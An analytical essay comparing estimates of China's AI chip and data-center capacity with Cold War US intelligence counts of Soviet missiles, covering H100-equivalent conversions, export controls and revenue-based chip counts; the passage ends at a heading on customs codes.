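# Counting AI Chips and Data Centers: A Modern Version of Cold War Missile Counting

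## What is counted: missiles, AI chips and data centers

Counting a rival's AI hardware means estimating, from outside, how many specialized chips and data centers another country can use to train and run AI models. American analysts now do this for China, much as US intelligence agencies did for Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' formal joint judgment on a question, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its 90% interval, which the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 1.8 to 4.8 million. In both cases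 the top of the range is roughly two and a half times the bottom.

A government counts a rival's missiles partly to decide how many of its own to build, but counts of AI chips mostly inform decisions about trade. The United States restricts which chips its companies may sell to China, and the value of this restriction depends on how much computing power China has without the restricted chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire attributes the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip partly to concern that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire argues from public data on chip performance and estimates of production that this concern was mistaken.

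Outsiders have to estimate the number of AI chips because those who know parts of the total have little reason to publish them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, relies on estimates even for Nvidia, since chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Smugglers hide their sales. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms with headquarters in China, and none provided the figure. Chips are also harder to count than Soviet launch sites, which were fixed in place and large enough to photograph. An AI chip fits in one hand, and a company in Beijing can use one in Malaysia without importing it. The data centers that house the chips are more like launch sites.

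### From wafer to data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train AI models and run them (inference). The usual reference is the H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia (2022) announced. Its core is a die, a single piece of processed silicon, which measures 814 square millimeters and has 80 billion transistors. Next to the die are five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of memory dies that hold data and supply it fast enough to keep up with the processor. The die and the memory share an interposer, a base layer of very dense wiring, and the finished assembly is called the package.

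People use "chip" for both the die and the package, and confusing the two can double a count. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two large dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of 6 million Blackwell processors outside China. Epoch AI's You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, worked out from small print on his slide that Huang was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million.

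Factories make dies on wafers, silicon discs usually 300 mm across, and then cut the dies apart. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the silicon must be extremely pure because defects lower the yield, the share of dies that work. A wafer has enough area for at most 86 dies the size of the H100's, but fewer fit because some space at the round edge is wasted.

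Large dies suffer most from defects. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield shrinks exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's chips, supposes that a phone chip of 137 square millimeters yields 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter, and at the same rate only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would come out clean. Huawei's recent designs fit this arithmetic. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At the defect rate in the phone example, the change would lift yield from about 18% to about 35%.

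Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts, because makers also sell dies with faults. Nvidia ships the main version of the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks active, a common way to use dies on which a few blocks have failed. But some packages fail during assembly, which wastes the good dies in them, so estimating the number of chips from the number of wafers requires both a die yield and a package yield.

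Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and nearly the whole world supply passes through TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM. China is building its own supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller Chinese firms also design AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates dies for Ascend. US controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Its best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation. China's largest memory maker, CXMT,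 has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

AI chips must be installed before they can be used. A data center provides the building, power equipment, cooling, storage, network switches, and servers with ordinary processors that direct the AI chips. Together these roughly double the electricity that the chips alone would draw. In China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to servers, networks and storage but not to cooling. The estimates are based partly on satellite imagery of the site.

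### Which chips may legally reach China

US export rules have changed often enough that the model of an Nvidia chip in China usually indicates when it arrived and whether the sale was legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules.

- October 2022: BIS restricted chips by arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, which ended legal sales of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips and nearly the same arithmetic speed.
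- October 2023: BIS barred the A800 and H800 too and set a much stricter limit on arithmetic. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but unusually fast memory.
- December 2024: Washington added controls on HBM, which Chinese designers had been stockpiling from abroad.
- April 2025: the Trump administration blocked the H20. Three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts, it reversed itself and said it would approve licenses.
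- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The law firm Pillsbury describes the BIS rule that followed on January 15, which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The last change had produced no deliveries by late February 2026, when a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that the two governments' conditions conflict. Washington requires Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Adding the licensed H200s to China's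 total would therefore have counted chips that had not been delivered.

None of these rules stops a Chinese company from renting computing power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips one for one makes little sense when one model is many times faster than another, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The recipe is to take the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips:

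H100e = N × P ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

N is the number of chips and P is the peak speed of one chip. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, but Epoch AI chose them because AI companies now widely use them for inference, and the major labs also use them for training.

Nvidia's specification table lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern in the data. Without sparsity, speeds are half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster, so the divisor is 1,979 trillion. Dividing another chip's speed without sparsity by the higher figure would halve its count.

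Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, counts as about half an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, gave the 950DT's 8-bit speed as 1 petaFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1.979 petaFLOPS, so each 950DT counts as 1 ÷ 1.979, or 0.505 H100e. Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 of the Ascend chips into one system, which would total about 4,140 H100e.

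The Ascend 910C is harder to convert to H100 equivalents because it has no native 8-bit floating-point mode. Epoch AI divides the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At the commonly quoted 800 trillion, the 910C comes out at 0.81 H100e, well above the newer 950DT. If instead the chip has to run 8-bit work in its 16-bit mode, the right divisor is the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion, and the result is 0.40. You and colleagues argue for something close to the higher value, assuming that the chip's speed with 8-bit integers is about double its 16-bit speed. The choice matters because, by their estimate, the 910C made up about 600,000 of Huawei's 800,000 AI chips in 2025.

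The unit also leaves out memory, networking and software, so an H20 can count as 0.15 H100e even though, in ChinaTalk's view, it arguably beats an H100 at inference.

### Capacity, stock, use and result

People arguing about China's AI hardware often mix up four quantities: what its factories could make, what the country has, what is running, and what the running chips achieve. After discussing the Soviet case, the report covers these in roughly this order.

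Counts based on factory capacity give the largest numbers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could start 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If all of those wafers went to Ascend dies, they would yield tens of millions a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 3 million dies at two per chip, because memory limits production. Estimates of capacity and output can therefore differ by a factor of about ten and both be correct.

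Estimates of chip output also differ in what they count. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of You and colleagues' estimate. They suspect that the official number covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, without TSMC dies or foreign HBM. If so, it measures how many chips Huawei could keep making if foreign parts ran out, while their estimate measures how many it actually made.

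The stock is everything a country holds or can use at a given date. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total consists of chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over a network, usually by renting them. Without these chips, the estimate falls to about 1.8 million H100e. Missile analysts never had this difficulty, because nobody could rent an ICBM. Ownership is a poor guide to use even inside one country, since most of the companies developing frontier AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

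Counts of AI chips may include chips that are not running. Epoch AI tries to count the chips that sellers have delivered, whether or not buyers have installed them, and does not subtract retired chips. ChinaTalk's total likewise does not subtract chips that have burned out. Epoch AI argues that retirements matter little while sales grow so quickly, since the last two years of shipments make up most of any stock. That seems right for the world as a whole, but less clearly so for smuggled chips, because Nvidia will not service them when they break.

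The output of running chips depends on much besides their number. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips generating text for users. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another on the same hardware.

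## How the United States counted Soviet missiles

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was building. They expected it to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four launchers. A study by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, compares the forecasts in National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-8-59, which the agencies drafted in late 1959 and issued in February 1960, with the numbers that analysts worked out afterwards. Bird and Bird reprint the study in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified papers.

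| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

This was the first estimate to use missiles on launchers, rather than all missiles, as its main measure. Analysts had realized how much equipment a crew needs to fire an ICBM, including a pad, fuel storage, guidance and communications. A missile without this equipment is a little like an AI chip without a data center.

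### Tests and round numbers

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In December, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Nobody had evidence of production on this scale, and accounts differ on where the number came from. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy whose chapter on the period Bird and Bird reprint, traces it to an Air Force forecast of about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, which was based partly on how many the analysts thought the Soviets needed to hit their American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts applied the same number to missiles. In an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the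 Nuclear Age* (1986), Stoertz said instead that analysts had arbitrarily selected the numbers 100 and 500, then estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviets could have that many missiles.

The agencies had good evidence on missile tests. An American radar in Turkey watched the test ranges, and a U-2 spy plane flew over the ICBM range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, two days after the first announcement. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the NIEs, wrote in a February 1961 note among Stoertz's papers that analysts were confident of having detected virtually all successful launches. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

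Missile tests could at least limit the estimates. By August 1958 the CIA had detected six Soviet ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington and CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number of firings was much higher. An interagency committee investigated and found no support for his claim. It guessed that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same radar could detect. Counting AI chip dies when the question is about packages is the same sort of mistake.

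Lanphier's data were weak, but he was right that the number of Soviet tests did not fit the forecast. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. The CIA had counted six, yet the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles deployed by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier took this as a sign that the CIA had missed tests, but over the following months Dulles and his staff concluded that the forecast was wrong.

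A panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft applied similar reasoning in August 1959. It had expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 test firings by then, but they had made 25. The panel concluded that the program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort and that the Soviets would deploy at most 400 to 500 missiles, possibly by late 1962. Forecasters then expected a slower buildup but still assumed there would be one. Parkinson and Potter point out that the main flaw in NIE 11-8-59 was that analysts did not know the Soviets had decided to deploy very few SS-6s, the missile being tested. The analysts' strongest evidence was continued testing, which wrongly suggested a larger deployment.

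### From an assumed factory to a number of launchers

Analysts explained their reasoning most fully in an annex to the June 1961 estimate, NIE 11-8-61, now public as the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). They assumed that a factory they had not found, probably in Kuybyshev, could reach a peak of 10 to 15 ICBMs a month by about mid-1960, after an 18-month buildup. A year at the full rate gives 120 to 180 missiles. The buildup, at half that rate on average, adds 90 to 135, which fits their total of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After subtracting missiles for tests, space launches and other uses, they had 125 to 200 left for the operational force.

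The agencies thought launch sites, rather than missiles, set the pace of deployment. Each site took about 18 to 24 months to build, longer than a missile, and had to be near a railway because the missile was so large. The agencies had examined about 100 areas where a report or a deduction suggested an ICBM site and were still studying about a dozen, but they had confirmed none outside the test range. They inferred from the layout of the test ranges that launchers came in pairs, and they thought a typical complex would have four or six. They also judged, from what they called the tempo of the program, that the Soviets were bringing 50 to 100 launchers into service each year. From these judgments, they estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational launchers at 10 to 15 complexes in mid-1961.

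None of these steps is foolish. But a confirmed launch site would have tied them to the facts, and without one the total depended heavily on what analysts thought the Soviets wanted. So they calculated how many launchers the Soviets would need in order to do various kinds of damage in a single salvo:

- about 50 to hit each of the 25 principal American metropolitan areas
- about 100 to severely damage the air bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the American nuclear bombers
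- about 200 to damage the less protected American missile sites as well
- 300 to 500 to add other military targets, such as air defenses.

Analysts did not know how much damage Soviet planners would consider enough, so they used American criteria in their calculations. They also knew of a private remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that 300 missiles were enough to destroy the United States. They warned that the calculations gave no firm basis for estimating Soviet goals, but still judged that the Soviets were working to build several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

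Agencies that shared this evidence reached very different totals. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), their 1960 figures for mid-1961 were 50 launchers (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) and 200 (Air Force). For mid-1963 they were 200, 400 and 700. By June 1961 the majority had come down to 50 to 100 for that month, and three dissents accompanied the estimate:

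- The Army and Navy put the force at "a few" launchers. They argued that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial program to build sites for so large a missile. The Soviets also usually built a prototype site at the test range first, and work on one had not appeared there until 1960.
- The State Department preferred 75 to 125 and thought 200 possible. Its intelligence director argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force that the evidence allowed, as well as the most probable one.
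- The Air Force estimated at least 120. It blamed Soviet secrecy for the lack of confirmed sites, and expected that if some suspected areas turned out to be innocent, others would replace them.

The last argument is hard to refute, since finding nothing at a suspected site would not count against it.

Budgets partly explain who held which view. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so had the opposite incentive. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly for this reason. Those figures were nevertheless the closest to the truth. I think this was because the Army and Navy had the better argument, since big construction projects leave traces. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, had similarly calculated that a program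 of 500 missiles would have needed hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000. There was no sign of them. British analysts, who started from different assumptions, also came closer on the Soviet ICBM but did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles.

### The "missile gap"

From 1958 Symington and other Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviets open a "missile gap", and John Kennedy made this an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Stoertz argued in the 1968 paper that the NIEs contributed to the alarm but did not cause it, and attributed it instead to the Soviet advances of 1957 and public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The agencies had neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates. Stoertz conceded that the NIEs had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects.

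Stoertz had been a Soviet specialist on the staff that produced the NIEs, so this is partly a defense of his own work, and Kaplan's account suggests it is too generous. The numbers did get out, but selectively. Symington and his allies heard mainly the Air Force figures. RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958, just before the forecasts began to fall. Its analysts carefully tested their conclusions against a range of assumptions, including Soviet forces of 150 and 250 missiles as cautious cases. But their range started from one agency's number, and they had no way of knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

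When the official estimates of Soviet missiles fell, many senators did not believe them. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap, explaining that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The following week, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking why the basis for the estimates had changed. CIA Director Allen Dulles replied that the agencies also had more evidence than before. They did have more evidence about missile tests, but Dulles still could not identify a deployed missile or show that there were none.

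### Looking for launchers that were not there

In early 1960 Dulles ordered a check of the Air Force's evidence. A working group from the military services, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, first met in February. In April it reported that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an NSA analyst. The forecast for mid-1960, then about two months away, was 35 missiles on launchers. Parkinson and Potter add that the group considered about 95 locations. It classed one as confirmed, none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and thought the rest doubtful or innocent.

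The disagreement continued, and the next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. U-2 flights had photographed the test centers but not most of the areas where the Soviets might deploy missiles, and the flights ended on May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. Searching a small part of the country revealed little about the rest, so to show that there was no large force, the agencies had to look nearly everywhere that one could be.

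The United States searched for Soviet ICBM sites with CORONA, its first photographic satellite program. CORONA's first fully successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though with much less detail. A December mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time. By the summer of 1961, satellites had found complexes under construction and shown that many suspected areas had none. Analysts could recognize the complexes because they closely resembled installations at the test ranges. By September, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

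Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have been enough. Together with the photographs, though, it explained the tests. The SS-6 flew well, but crews could not keep it fueled for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller successor.

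On September 6, Cabell, the acting director of the CIA, told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. The formal revision, NIE 11-8/1-61, followed on September 21. Its text, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end included a few launchers at Tyuratam and one operational complex, and the high end allowed for a few more complexes that the agencies had not detected. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers. Even 10 to 25 was too high by the later count, but the error had shrunk from well over a hundred launchers to between 6 and 21.

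The same estimate had a good forecast for mid-1963, and it is easy to see why. For the low case, analysts assumed that the Soviets were building six complexes of eight launchers and would start two more by the end of the year, on top of about 10 existing launchers. For the high case they assumed eight complexes under construction, four more to come, and 25 existing launchers:

Low: 10 + (8 × 8) = 74

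High: 25 + (12 × 8) = 121

U.S. analysts rounded their forecast for mid-1963 to between 75 and 125 Soviet launchers, and the actual number was 91. A site took at least 18 months to build, so most of the launchers that would be ready by then had to be under construction already or about to start. The analysts therefore made their forecast largely by counting building sites.

The agencies had been right that Soviet industry could build missiles in quantity, but most of the missiles it had built could not reach the United States. In the same estimate, they put the number of medium-range launchers, most of them aimed at Europe, at 250 to 300, about what they had thought before.

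### Good counts and low forecasts

By October 1963 the agencies had identified 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers in various stages of construction. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the text of NIE 11-8-63, lists 105 to 120 of these as operational, plus about 15 launchers at Tyuratam. Analysts expected 205 to 235 operational launchers in mid-1964, a range about 15% wide, and 400 to 700 in mid-1969.

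That second forecast was much too low. In the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers on October 1, 1972. The forecast was for 1969, so growth over the next three years accounts for part of the difference, and 120 of the launchers may have been meant for targets in Europe. But the 1963 analysts, who had counted the existing missiles well, also badly underestimated how many new ones the Soviets would deploy. Their high case included somewhat more than 200 launchers for a new type of missile. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972), a table from May, lists 1,318 launchers for newer missiles and only 209 for the two older types.

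They had also misjudged what the Soviets wanted. In the CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964), the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match American numbers, because of the cost and because it would expect the United States to respond. They predicted a force of "some hundreds of launchers" by the end of the decade. In 1972 they gave nearly the opposite explanation for the buildup, writing that Soviet leaders had recognized in the early 1960s that they were inferior and had set out to match, then surpass, the number of American ICBMs.

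The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, part of a later official history, acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s generally fell short, by about as many launchers as earlier ones had overshot. It adds that the error was a far smaller percentage of the force, because the force was much larger, and that near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. It attributes the shortfall to analysts' failure to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to equal or exceed American deployments. According to the Wilson Center, however, people in both the intelligence agencies and the Johnson administration came to regard the estimates as problematic from the mid-1960s, and the 1966 and 1967 NIEs differed significantly on future ICBM numbers. CIA analysts were still evaluating the forecasting record in 1976 and 1989.

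The Air Force could claim some vindication, because it had argued since the start of the decade that the Soviets wanted military superiority. But in June 1961 it had forecast that they would have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, and they reached that number only several years later. This seems to me a serious error, even if the Air Force was roughly right about Soviet ambitions, because the timing mattered. In 1961 American planners feared that a Soviet force could destroy SAC's bases before the United States had many missiles in hardened silos. By the time the Soviet force was large, the United States had those silos.

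### Launchers, warheads and accuracy

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first strategic arms limitation agreements, SALT I, in May 1972. One of them froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers on each side. The Soviet limit was 1,618 by the CIA's count, with 1,527 launchers in operation and 91 under construction. The American limit was 1,054.

Launchers suited such an agreement because each side could check the other's number with its own satellites. A silo takes many months to build and is visible from above during construction. Missiles are much harder to count because a country can keep spares indoors. In 1961 analysts assumed three operational missiles for every two launchers, and total production about 50% above operational needs, but they admitted they had little evidence for these ratios. Satellite images also cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose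 cone.

The number of warheads became important once a single missile could carry several. By 1972 the Soviets had tested a version of the SS-11, their most numerous ICBM, with three warheads that could not be aimed separately. They had also tested a version of the much larger SS-9 with three warheads, and American agencies disagreed about whether those could be aimed at different targets. Warheads that cannot be aimed separately fall near one another and mainly help to get past defenses or damage a city, while three that can be aimed separately allow one missile to attack three silos. An attacker needs at least 1,000 single-warhead missiles to aim at 1,000 silos, but only 334 missiles if each carries three independently aimed warheads. A freeze on launchers does not limit this change, because the number of launchers stays the same.

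Accuracy matters at least as much against a silo, since a warhead has to land close by. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If misses are equally likely in every direction and follow a normal distribution, the chance that one warhead destroys its target is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R ÷ CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the target. In the 1972 estimate, the agencies' figures for the SS-9's CEP in test flights ran from 0.4 to 0.7 nautical miles. Suppose that R is 0.4 nautical miles. At the better accuracy each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo, and at the worse one about 20%. To reach a 90% chance, if misses are independent, an attacker would need four warheads in the first case and eleven in the second. Analysts who agreed exactly on the number of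 SS-9 launchers could therefore disagree by a factor of nearly three about what the force could do.

The SS-9's range was also uncertain. At least three quarters of the deployed SS-9s were of a heavier type that had never flown far enough in tests to reach any base of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. The agencies thought it could reach them all if it burned more of its fuel and carried no test instruments. The SS-11, with a CEP of about one nautical mile, was suitable only for unprotected targets. In 1972 the agencies concluded that the Soviets would need several times as many SS-9s, at their existing capabilities, to seriously threaten the Minuteman force as a whole. The total of 1,527 launchers does not reflect these limits on the missiles' capabilities.

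People who distrusted the launcher count disagreed about what should replace it. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts a mid-1970s debate about throw weight, the payload a missile can carry toward its target. Some Americans argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in "residual potential", the combined throw weight of the launchers that would remain after a first nuclear attack. Other experts doubted that this measure was relevant, and the United States was ahead in number of warheads.

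## Sales figures and customs records

In 1961 American analysts had to guess at the output of a missile factory they had never found. Analysts counting the chips that Nvidia legally sold to China have better data, because Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter and customs agencies publish the value of goods that cross their borders. But both sources are mostly in dollars, and it is hard to work out how many chips those dollars represent.

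### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each model Nvidia has sold with one division:

N = R × s ÷ p

R is Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware in a quarter, s is the share of that revenue from one chip model, and p is that model's average price.

Revenue is the most reliable of the three. Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI uses only compute, which is 80–85% of the total. Compute includes a little software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI assumes make up 1–5%. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion, nine times the figure from two years earlier.

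The split by model is less certain. Epoch AI estimates the shares from executives' statements to investors. Nvidia executives said, for example, that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue, and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter.

Prices are the weakest input because Nvidia negotiates them privately. Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and sets a price range for each model and year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers. A server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, so Nvidia's revenue per chip is somewhat higher than the price of a bare chip. Epoch AI made its ranges wide enough to allow for this.

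The H20 is the easiest case to follow because Nvidia made it for China and it brought in about 13% of compute revenue while its sale was legal. In the fiscal year ending January 2025, that share of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue was $13.3 billion, or 1.09 million chips at Epoch AI's central price of about $12,200. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth at about $11,400 each, or 0.40 million chips. The total is about 1.5 million chips, with a range from 1.24 million at Epoch AI's highest prices to 1.79 million at its lowest.

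Epoch AI checked its model against the totals Jensen Huang gave in late 2025, which were 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell packages. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is about 2% lower than Huang's, but its count is too high for the older chips and too low for Blackwell. This pattern would result if Epoch AI had assigned some Blackwell revenue to the older chips. It may also have set Blackwell prices too high.

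This agreement is a little weaker than it looks. Huang also said that the 4 million older chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributed about $126 billion in revenue to those chips, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI then raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's numbers, so the check was not fully independent of the model.

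Estimates for China have a bigger problem, because Huang's totals left out Chinese sales. The closest thing to a check on the H20 is a Reuters report that analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million chips, worth more than $12 billion. That fits the calculation above, but the analysts may have done the same division to get their number.

### Legal sales to China

ChinaTalk takes its figures for Nvidia's China-only models from Epoch AI's data and adds estimates for the A100 and for AMD. It gives unrounded counts, such as 1,495,352 H20s, but these are only as precise as the prices used to calculate them, so the table gives rounded figures.

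| Chip | Sold to China until | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | April 2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power. At Epoch AI's central prices, Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, compared with about $32,000 for A800s and H800s. They were partly paying for the H20's fast memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure. Spending is therefore a poor guide to the number of H100-equivalents bought, even for chips from one company.

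ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and it attributes most of the width to the A100. Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, so the model name doesn't indicate the buyer's country, whereas an A800 or H20 was almost certainly for China. But the A100 cannot explain the whole range, because removing all 62,000 H100e of A100s would lower the total to about 400,000, still above the bottom of the interval. The price of the H20 also matters, since moving it from one end of Epoch AI's range to the other changes the total by about 80,000.

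The AMD figures are less certain, though too small to matter much. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308Xs, AMD's counterpart to the H20, while You et al. thought it unclear whether AMD had ever shipped the chip in volume. ChinaTalk also converts each MI308X to 0.66 H100e, which seems too high for a chip AMD designed to meet the export limits that held the H20 to 0.15. AMD is generally harder to track because it usually reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as one total.

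The total leaves out the H200s that Washington began to allow in January 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them for China by early March, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, and then reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so if Beijing admits the chips in Hong Kong, they will more than double the computing power that China had bought legally before.

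Revenue figures also don't show where a chip goes after its first sale. Nvidia records a sale to a Malaysian buyer the same way whether the server stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shanghai. Smuggled chips are therefore already counted in Nvidia's worldwide total, but under another country. Analysts use customs records to find out where those chips went.

### Customs codes

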